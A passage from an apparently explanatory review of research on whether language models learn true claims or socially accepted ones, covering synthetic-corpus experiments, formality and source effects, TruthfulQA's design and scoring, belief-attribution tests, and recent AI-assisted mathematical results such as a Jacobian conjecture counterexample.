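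The main defence of these filters is that much of what they delete, such as pornographic spam and strings of insults, contains few checkable claims. Abusive pages also often make false claims, such as invented crime figures about a minority. Some researchers want stricter filters. Dodge and colleagues cite Luccioni and Viviano, who found hate speech and adult content in Common Crawl.

Suppose the deleted pages contain 10% of all claims, and 95% of the claims on the surviving pages are true. If 98% of the deleted claims were true, filtering lowers overall accuracy from 95.3% to 95%. If only 80% were true, filtering raises it from 93.5% to 95%. Accuracy changes little in either case, even if the filter removes most of the web's claims about a subject such as syphilis.

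## Controlled training: which of two conflicting claims a model learns

Deleting a web page removes its claims, style and source together, so comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered text can't show which of these mattered. Researchers can separate them by writing the training text themselves. They choose which claims are false, how often each claim appears, its style, and whether the falsehoods agree with each other. They can then change one property and train again. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues used made-up corpora like these to find out which properties of the training text determine whether a model relies on what it learned in training or on what its prompt says.

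Social acceptability is missing from made-up corpora because they have no readers to object to a claim. The experiments instead vary properties that usually accompany acceptability, such as frequency and a formal style.

### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

Mathematics suits this work because a computer can check every answer. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct solution for simplifying 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* ends with 2*x* + 15, and a wrong one might end with 2*x* + 11. Correct and wrong solutions are equally frequent and look alike, so a model that only copied frequencies would give them equal probability.

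Krestnikov compared two kinds of wrong solution. Random errors are plausible slips that differ from problem to problem. Coherent errors apply the same false rule to every problem of a given type, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*, which turns 3(2*x* + 5) into 6*x* + 5.

The usual test compares the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, which makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model only copies the frequencies in its training text, and so gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each of ten possible errors 5%. When the test compares the correct answer with one of these errors, the correct answer has 50/55, or 91%, of their combined probability.

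Krestnikov's corrected share counts all the errors:

*S* = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(*e*)]

The sum covers every wrong answer *e* that the error-generating program could have produced. A model that copies frequencies scores exactly 50%, no matter how many errors are possible.

With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters had a corrected share of 59.0%. On the same problems, the correct answer had 77.6% of the probability when compared only with the error in the corpus, and was the more probable of the two in 87.4% of cases. These two older measures therefore overstated the model's lead over neutral by a factor of three to four. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared with either a correct answer or an incorrect one, gave almost the same corrected share, 59.4%.

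A share of 59% is a modest preference, since a model that chose among these answers in proportion to their probabilities would still be wrong 41% of the time. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus, with shares of 19%, 32% and 44% at 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters. Low scores at these sizes partly reflect weak arithmetic. In a separate check, models of 3.5 million parameters trained only on correct solutions scored 64%, where a perfect model would score 100%. On the second corpus, the preference appeared from 12 million parameters upwards.

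The coherent false rule did about as well as the truth. Corrected shares were between 43.5% and 48.8% on the main corpus, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When writing their own solutions, models with 86 million parameters also did worse after training with the coherent rule, solving 35.5% of problems correctly, compared with 52.8% after training with random errors.

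Ordinary prose gave a similar result. Krestnikov replaced the names in Wikipedia paragraphs using one fixed list of substitutions. Models trained on both versions preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

The one exception was an experiment that varied how complicated the false rule was. The correct answer had an advantage over the simplest false rule at every model size, from 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov built that rule differently from the others and can't say which of its properties caused the different result. A consistent false rule therefore doesn't always do as well as the truth.

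### Predictable errors

A coherent rule differs from random errors in several ways, so to isolate predictability, Krestnikov kept the list of possible wrong answers fixed and varied the method for choosing among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined how far the wrong answer was from the right one. A model could learn this pattern and predict the error in a new problem. Harder versions used two digits, three digits or all the numbers in the problem.

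| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Corrected share for the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers, a pattern no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits | 47.6–48.8% |
| From two digits | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| One false rule throughout | 49.3–50.7% |

Krestnikov used models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, but tried the two-digit and three-digit versions only at the two smallest sizes. The right answer kept its advantage only when the model could not predict the error.

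A model can have a share below 50% and still give the truth more probability than the predicted error. At 474 million parameters in the one-digit version, the right answer got about 43% of the probability, the error that the pattern selected got 24%, and all other wrong answers got 32%. The low share could come from the influence of the false pattern or from weaker arithmetic, and the saved results can't separate the two. The random and one-digit corpora also contained different problems, so one may have taught arithmetic better than the other.

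### Outnumbering the truth

When the coherent false rule supplied more than half of the solutions, small models followed it. Models with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, 85% when it made up 70%, and 90% when it made up 80%. Comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one is fair here, because the rule allows only one wrong answer to each problem. But this measure counts slight and strong preferences equally, so the 72% is not the probability that the models gave to the false answer.

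Random errors mislead a model less than consistent ones. In another corpus, each problem appeared once with a correct solution and four times with random errors, so a model that copied frequencies would give the correct answer 20% of the time. Models with 86 million parameters gave it 36% of the time, or 31% on problems where the right and wrong answers were equally long. Similarly, if 80 of 100 pages each give a different wrong date for a battle, a reader can still find the right date because it is the only one that recurs, but this doesn't work if all 80 give the same wrong date.

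Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version of the paper. One was that models favour the truth more strongly as the false system becomes more complicated, which was the main evidence for the title's idea that training favours whichever set of claims the model can store most compactly. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from two to ten, the correct answer won 90% of single comparisons instead of 79%, but its corrected share fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The apparent gain came from dividing the errors among more forms. The other withdrawn claims were that a preference for truth appears at every model size and that models prefer coherent errors to the truth, a result caused by the errors' length. Compression remains a possible explanation, but Krestnikov has not measured it.

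Tying a consistent falsehood to other material may lead a model to reject it. When the corpus linked the false rule's answers to checks from another area of mathematics, models preferred the correct solution in 60% to 71% of pairs, compared with 47% to 51% without the checks. The success account predicts this kind of effect, since the false claim now makes other text harder to predict. But Krestnikov did not calculate the corrected share for this corpus, so the gain may be smaller than it looks.

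### Learning which writers agree

Nothing in Krestnikov's corpora identifies who wrote a solution. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when a model can tell writers apart. They invented several operators, each with two possible meanings. An operator that could mean addition or subtraction, for example, would give either 5 or 1 when applied to 3 and 2. For each operator, they picked one meaning at random and called it true. Every equation began with a label for its writer. Truthful writers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful writers at most 20%.

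A small transformer learned from equations by seven writers, A to G. In one version of the corpus, A and B were truthful about all four operators and C about none. In the other, A, B and C were each truthful about two of the four. Writers D to G used only the first three operators in both versions. G was truthful about all three and D about none. The researchers then asked the model to complete equations that used the fourth operator and were attributed to these four writers.

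In the first version, the model predicted true answers from G and false answers from D, although its training data contained no examples of either using that operator. The second version did not produce this pattern, and the model tended to predict a false answer from G, whose nearest match was A, a writer who was truthful about the first two operators but not the fourth. A separate experiment had a consistent result. When the truthful writers formed a group, probes were better at predicting whether the model would answer truthfully.

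Because the researchers chose the true meanings at random, they could have swapped the labels "true" and "false" without changing any equation. The model had learned which writers agree with each other, and the corpus contained no information about which group was right. Astronomers agree with each other across many topics, but people who believe that the Moon landings were a hoax and that the Earth is flat may do so too.

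Joshi and colleagues also looked for groups of this kind in a larger model, Stanford's instruction-following Alpaca. A probe of its internal activity as it processed a question could predict somewhat better than chance whether its answer would be truthful. They then trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions in *TruthfulQA* and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. Human judges rated 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7%. Training on false answers reduced the figure to 6.7%. Training on ordinary trivia or search questions also lowered it, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement.

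Some of the improvement may arise because "no" is often the correct answer in the dataset. On a separate set of 83 misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, a drop too large to be chance. The evidence that falsehood carries over between topics is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

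The researchers also define truthful text as text that most experts accept, so a model that imitated writers whom experts approve of would do equally well. The acceptability account also depends on groups of like-minded writers, since members of a community usually accept many of the same claims.

### Formal text wins

Writers can also differ only in style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts: a date and place of birth, a university, a subject of study and an employer. Five short texts in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. For example, Olivia Hamilton might be born in Nanjing in 2012 in a newspaper-style text and in Paris in 1803 in a novel-style one.

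After training on these texts, Llama 2 7B was tested on which version of each fact it gave a higher probability in a short, plain sentence. A model with no preference would choose each style's version half the time.

| First style | Second style | How often the first style's version won |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
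| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |

These people don't exist, so neither version is true, and both are equally frequent, which means style alone produced the differences. The newspaper version also beat the novel version, by 64.8% to 35.2%, when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the result wasn't simply due to the text resembling the test. The preference for newspapers over social media appeared in all four models tested at about 7 billion parameters, including two Chinese models trained on Chinese versions of the texts. It ranged from 57% to 77%, and in one family of models it grew with size.

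Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour a style when its claims tend to agree with the rest of the training text. Unlike novels, newspapers mostly repeat facts that appear elsewhere. To test this explanation, they attributed the texts to invented sources, for example by adding "According to" and the name of a made-up newspaper. For some of the people described, they also included texts with no named source, which agreed with one group of newspapers more often than the other. The model then favoured that group's claims about other people, for whom each group had only one text. It could do this even when the groups differed only in whether a periodical's issue number was above or below 1,000.

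The same method removed the preference for newspapers when other texts supported the novels' facts as often as the newspapers', and reversed it when they supported the novels' facts nine times out of ten. This shows that agreement with other text can change how much a style counts. It doesn't prove that the original preference arose this way, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment in pretraining.

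A source that reports ordinary facts correctly can therefore make a model more likely to learn its false claims. A newspaper that reports thousands of football scores and election dates correctly agrees with most other text about them. If it then states a falsehood about a massacre, a model that has learned to favour the newspaper's style or name will give that claim extra weight too. This may be one reason training on scripted state news changed Llama 2's answers about China.

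### A truth signal without style or source

Ravfogel and colleagues removed both clues by training small models on paired statements that name no writer and have no style. The models still developed a signal separating correct pairs from random ones, and the researchers worked out how the simplest version computes it.

Suppose the first statement names the capital of France. The words "the capital of France" activate the network's memorised answer, "Paris", and the answer on the page then adds a pattern with the opposite sign. If the page says "Paris", the two patterns largely cancel out, but if it says "Rome", both remain. The network then rescales its total activity to a fixed size. After a match, little of the two patterns is left, so the rescaling strengthens the model's prediction for the second statement, whereas after a mismatch they take up much of the fixed size and the prediction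 is less confident.

The model learned the facts before the signal appeared. In one experiment it had memorised the correct answers within 1,000 training steps, but the signal emerged only after about 7,500 steps, or roughly a million examples. The signal appeared later when a larger share of the examples was correct. It still emerged when 99.9% were correct, but when all were correct, it did not emerge in fully trainable models. A filter would therefore have to remove almost every falsehood to prevent the signal from emerging in such a model. The researchers also trained small transformers on sentences about real facts, such as where someone worked, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. These models also learned the facts before the signal appeared.

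The signal detects a mismatch with the memorised answer, so a model that had memorised "five" as the number of senses would treat a correct physiology page as mistaken.

The false statements in these examples are also random, so they don't form a rival system. Suppose instead that every false example gave the same wrong answer to each question. If a proportion ρ of examples is correct, a model that can't tell correct examples from false ones has an average loss of *H*(ρ) on the second answer, where *H* is the entropy formula from Ravfogel and colleagues' original setting. A model that can tell them apart has a loss of zero, since both systems are now fully predictable. Separating the systems therefore again reduces the loss by *H*(ρ), or one bit when they are equally common, but at equal frequency it gives the model no reason to treat either as the true one.

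### Falsehoods with every mark of truth

Consistency, source and style can all serve as proxies for truth, and on most topics they indicate the same answer. They all fail when a falsehood is consistent, formally written and common. The old count of 48 human chromosomes had all three properties, and the writers who repeated it were right about most other things.

Other divergence cases lack some of these properties. "Your poem was lovely!" is informal and refers to a different poem each time, so the false instances don't repeat a single claim. A partisan falsehood may be consistent within one party and contradicted by the other, so a model could learn both answers, as Joshi and colleagues' model learned to distinguish two groups of writers. The experiments therefore suggest that outdated consensus and state-promoted claims are more likely to mislead a model than polite falsehoods or scattered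 rumours.

A model that tracked acceptability would make many of the same mistakes as one that favoured consistent claims. Members of a community correct each other, which tends to remove scattered errors and leave one agreed version. Because acceptance can make claims consistent in this way, a model that favoured consistent claims would appear to track acceptability even if it had learned nothing about what people object to.

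An experimenter could separate truth from social acceptability by adding objections to a made-up corpus. The claims could be sums in an invented notation, half of them right and half wrong, so that a model could work out the truth from other examples. Every claim would appear equally often, in the same style and from equally reliable writers. Replies would object to half of the right sums and half of the wrong ones, and the rest would get neutral replies of the same length. A model that tracked acceptability would give higher scores to sums that drew no objection, whether or not they were right. None of the four experiments included such replies.

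### From small models to large ones

Some evidence suggests that these effects persist in larger models. Krestnikov found the contrast between random and coherent errors in a model with 3.08 billion parameters, about 36 times the size of the largest model in the main experiments. In the models Li and colleagues tested, the preference for formal text grew with size. Llama 3 8B assigned lower probability to correct endings after false sentences, as Ravfogel and colleagues' simple model predicts.

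But architecture may matter as well as size. A 413-million-parameter model with an older, GPT-2-like design scored 51.2% against random errors, while a newer design of nearly the same size scored 56.8%. The runs with billions of parameters also covered less than half of their training text, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

Most tests of finished models use conflicts between documents in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that a source's characteristics affect which of two conflicting claims models accept, but that repeating a claim can reverse the preference. Instructions in the prompt did not fully prevent this, but further training made models less sensitive to repetition while keeping their original preferences between sources. Here too, frequency can outweigh source, although the facts were invented and all the text was in English.

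*The SMeL Test* (2025) shows that a model may recognise a poor source without ignoring it. Researchers told models to disregard untrustworthy documents and to answer "I don't know" if they had no reliable source. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information almost every time. Models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, so they seem able to distinguish sources by quality. Larger models in the Gemma and Llama families were no better at ignoring bad sources than smaller ones. The test is more than a year old, and current models may do better.

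Reading a document in a prompt also differs from learning it in training. Kim and colleagues describe how models tend to keep to what they learned in training when they are confident of a fact, and to follow the prompt when the fact is less familiar. Models have no such confidence about invented facts, so experiments that use them probably overstate how easily a source or a repeated claim can sway a model on well-known subjects.

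The largest difference between Krestnikov's main corpora and web text may be how much other text bears on a claim. In those corpora, little contradicts the rule that *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* except the correct solutions. The web also has many bills, spreadsheets and programs that only make sense under the correct rule. Far less web text would conflict with a false claim about how many senses people have.

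## Tests of finished models where the accepted answer is false

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built *TruthfulQA* in 2021 to test whether a model repeats mistakes that people really make, which experiments with invented facts can't show. It has 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies, and the developers expected some people to get each one wrong. GPT-3's answers included the false claims that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis and that first cousins can't legally marry in California.

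The developers separate two causes of false answers. The first is that the model has not learned a task well enough from its training text, as when GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). The second is that the false answer is likely in the training text, as with the knuckles answer, and they call this kind of answer an imitative falsehood. A model that predicts text better should make fewer mistakes of the first kind and more of the second.

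### Questions chosen against GPT-3

The developers tested their draft questions on the largest GPT-3 model several times and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 based on what they had learned about its weaknesses, without testing these on the model first.

Because of this selection, a score on the test doesn't measure how often a model repeats misconceptions in general. Suppose GPT-3 always answers 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly and gets the other 400 right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy on the 400 questions kept for the test is 50%. A second model that is equally accurate overall but makes unrelated mistakes would still score 80% on those 400. Part of a later model's lead over GPT-3 may therefore exist because the questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3 and not for the later model.

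The best version of GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. But the scoring counted "No comment" and "I don't know" as true, and only 21% of the answers were both true and informative. The human score of 94% comes from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet, so it measures what a careful person can look up rather than what most people believe.

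The test measures whether answers are true, but the developers didn't survey how many people believe each false answer. They only assumed that these answers were popular. Some of GPT-3's false answers were not. When asked for a reasonable defence against a suspected vampire, the model recommended inviting them into your home, the opposite of what folklore advises.

The answer key is good enough for the test's purpose. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with it on 7. In a random sample of claims, that many wrong labels would obscure the real cases where the truth and the accepted answer differ, but most of this test's questions are meant to be such cases. If 7% of the labels are wrong, a model that follows the truth 90% of the time would score 84%, and one that follows the popular error 90% of the time would score 16%.

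### Larger models gave more false answers

The largest models were generally the least truthful in their families. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, a set of open models similar to GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than a family member one-sixtieth its size. Small models avoided some falsehoods by giving answers with little information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered, "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

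Evasion can't explain the whole decline, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version. There the score for each question is

*S* = Σ *P*(true answers) / [Σ *P*(true answers) + Σ *P*(false answers)]

where *P* is the probability the model gives to each written answer. A model can't raise this score by declining to answer. No model did significantly better than guessing.

Several checks suggest that the larger models were imitating people and not just confused by odd questions. When the developers changed one to three words in each question to make ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. When they reworded the original questions, the largest models still did worse than smaller ones. The decline with size also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which the developers had not used to select questions. The developers acknowledge that these checks could miss a weakness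 related to the meaning of the questions.

Because the GPT models in this comparison were all base models, these old results are more useful than newer scores for studying what web text teaches. They show that models that predict web text better can repeat popular errors more often, as both the success account and the acceptability account allow. There is also a hint that GPT-3 hadn't learned the correct answers to questions where it gave popular ones. Prompts that encouraged truthfulness made it more truthful but did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative, so they mainly made it evade more questions. However, a few prompts are a weak way to draw out what a model has learned.

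### Later scores and the influence of raters

The test's developers predicted that making models five times larger would help much less than further training on human feedback or chosen examples. Models released soon afterwards did better, but still much worse than the human participant. One was InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on the test before training on ratings, but much better afterwards.

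Rater feedback makes it hard to tell why a finished model answers correctly. A rater who knows that knuckle-cracking doesn't cause arthritis will mark the popular answer down, and the model will learn to avoid it regardless of what it learned from web text. For many of these questions, "that's a myth" is also the socially acceptable reply among educated raters, so truth and acceptability coincide for them even though they diverge among people who repeat the myth. A better test of a finished model would use errors that its raters share, perhaps including the claim that humans have only five senses.

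Leakage is another problem. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so later web crawls may include them, along with articles that quote them. If a model that would otherwise get 60% right has memorised the answers to 40% of the questions, its score rises to 76%. Memorising the correct answer to a question about mirrors doesn't make a model better at recognising other superstitions. When training data is open, as Olmo 3's is, developers can search it for the questions and report the score on those that don't appear.

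Test questions that leak into training data can even improve a model's answers to questions it hasn't seen, because the model may learn what the test's correct answers tend to look like. That may be why Joshi and colleagues' training helped Alpaca much more on the test's remaining questions than on other misconceptions.

Automatic grading adds its own errors. The developers trained a version of GPT-3 to judge answers. It agreed with human graders 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen, and it was right 89.5% of the time on the human participant's answers. If it misjudged true and false answers at the same rate, it would give a person whose answers were 94% true a score of about 85%. Small differences between models near the top of the scale therefore mean little, especially as the answer key also contains some errors.

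### Users who hold a false belief

Asking a model how many people believe a claim, and separately whether the claim is true, works only if the model can distinguish the two questions.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested a simpler version of this skill, the ability to keep a claim separate from the fact that someone believes it. They collected 500 true statements from reference works and made a false version of each, for example by moving the invention of QR codes from Japan to the UK. They used these statements to build 13,000 questions, which they gave to 15 models, including members of the GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 families.

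In one task, the user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, and then asks, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is always yes. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the belief was true but only 54.4% of the time when it was false. For example, when a user said they believed "octothorpe" was another name for the % sign, one model replied "No" and explained that the word means the # sign.

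A simple explanation fits these averages quite well. Suppose that in some share of cases *m* the model answers whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it, and that it always recognises a false claim. Accuracy on false beliefs is then 1 − *m*, so *m* is 45.6%. The models confirmed true statements about 86% of the time, so accuracy on true beliefs should be

1 − 0.456 × (1 − 0.86) = 0.94

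which is close to the observed 92.1%. But this can't be the only mistake they make. GPT-4o sometimes answered that the user's belief was impossible to determine, as it did for the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. The models also did much better, at 80.7%, when the belief belonged to someone else. They could evidently handle the grammar, so the trouble may come from a habit of correcting the user, which post-training could have taught them.

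The models based their corrections on what they had memorised, which wasn't always true. When a user reported believing that Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield had won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, GPT-4o denied that they had won. The belief was true, but the prize was too recent to be in the model's training data. Suzgun and colleagues also found that models judged statements about six points more accurately when the speaker began with "I know".

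This test of 2024 models doesn't set truth against popular belief, because hardly anyone thinks that QR codes come from the UK. But it is relevant to designing a test that does. If a model answers "Do most people think so?" as though asked "Is it true?", its two answers will be the same even if it has learned both what is true and what most people think. The experimenter should first check that the model can report that people hold a belief it labels false.

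### Mathematical results that experts did not expect

In most of these tests, somebody had already published the correct answer. Several AI systems have recently reached mathematical conclusions that no earlier text had established, some of which contradicted what experts expected.

One is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The textbook method for two *n*-by-*n* grids takes about *n*³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2 because the result has *n*² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) describes reaching 2 as the field's aim.

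In November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication can't be lower than 9/4. Methods it had published in October already came arbitrarily close to 9/4, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. A Russian report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), explains that any method needs at least ½*n*^(9/4) multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. For two million-by-million matrices that is about 16 trillion, or 16 for each entry in the result. The proof is by contradiction. It shows that faster matrix multiplication would make it possible to compress networks that check separate lists for repeated entries below a size already known to be necessary.

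Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the prospect of proving any exponent above 2 surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson most, and that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the exponent is 2. A proof can settle this regardless of how many people support each side. OpenAI published a version of its proof for the checking program Lean, covering calculations that don't use division.

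Multiplying whole numbers is a clearer case of a false expectation. In 1971 Schönhage and Strassen conjectured that the best possible method for two *n*-bit numbers takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps. Harvey and van der Hoeven found a method that fast in *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. The University of New South Wales profile *David Harvey* (2019) describes this as settling one part of the conjecture. The other part, that nothing faster exists, turned out to be false when OpenAI published a method in October 2026 that takes slightly fewer steps. A summary quoted by thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI* calls this probably the most shocking result of that release, because very few people would have predicted it.

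In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to the mathematician Thomas Bloom, as Marcus relays in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, those who had worked on it largely shared Erdős's belief that it was true. So they had mostly tried to prove it, while the model kept searching for a counterexample.

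OpenAI has also proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption that some problems are too hard to solve quickly, is false. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that the hypothesis was widely believed and that hundreds of papers relied on it. A model that only followed the majority view in expert text would have strongly favoured the hypothesis.

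### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which combine their inputs by addition and multiplication. If such a map can be reversed in the neighbourhood of every point, the conjecture says, it can be reversed as a whole. In July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable:

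*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

The Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, and because it is never zero, *F* is reversible near every point. Yet *F* sends both (0, 0, −¼) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−¼, 0, 0), so the input can't be determined from that output. For the first point, *x* and *y* are zero, so only the *z* at the start of the formula is left. For the second, the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −¼, and the other two cancel to zero.

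Checking the map is much easier than finding it. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that the determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them had to be zero. Each of the three components of a general map of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks brute force would be highly unlikely to find such an example. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with another proof checker, Isabelle. The announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so people also contributed to the discovery.

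Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed about the conjecture, and it answered that they were divided. This is weaker evidence about expert opinion than the other results. In the same reply, a day or two after the announcement, Claude said that the conjecture was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. It was repeating an outdated consensus about a problem that a Claude model had just helped to solve. A model doesn't retain what it discovers while working on a problem unless developers train it on the result.

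### What these discoveries say about truth-tracking

The results show that a model can help reach a truth that no earlier text stated, at least where people or programs can check the reasoning. Imitating the most common answer could not have produced these proofs. The situation resembles that of the shrinking town, where the text contains the evidence but nobody has drawn the conclusion.

It is unclear whether the models gained this ability from web text or from later training, because their developers have published little about how they trained them. OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model, and OpenAI had tuned the unit distance model to reason at length before answering. Training on problems with checkable answers would be a natural way to produce such a model, but no published details show how much it contributed.

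Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and it solved 372, or 9%. OpenAI published the model's internal reasoning for ten problems but no data on which ones it failed to solve. This is the reverse of the selection problem in *TruthfulQA*, whose developers kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong. We would need to know how often a model also produced a bad proof of the expected answer to tell whether it resists expert opinion.

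A system can also find truths without containing a model that tracks them. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing a valid proof on each attempt, and a checker discards the failures, 5,000 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one valid proof. In that system, the checker separates true from false. Blind guessing can't plausibly explain the Jacobian map, so something in that search must have guided it towards promising candidates.

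Supporters of the acceptability account can reply that mathematicians accept or reject individual steps in a proof as well as conclusions. A model that had learned which steps they accept could follow them to a conclusion that no mathematician expected. But mathematicians accept those steps because they lead from true statements only to true ones, so a model that reliably followed this standard would also be tracking truth. A proof differs in this way from a polite compliment, which a community can accept without anyone checking whether it is true.

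An experimenter could learn more by taking a model whose training text ends before October 2026 and asking it, before and after it works on the problem, for the probability that the matrix exponent is 2. Suppose it answers 80% at first, then finds the proof of 9/4 and lowers its answer to 1%. Its first answer would match expert opinion, and the change would come from the argument. The experimenter should also give it an equally long proof that contains one hidden mistake and reaches a wrong exponent. If the model lowered its answer just as far after reading that proof, it would be responding to how a proof looks and not to whether it is valid.
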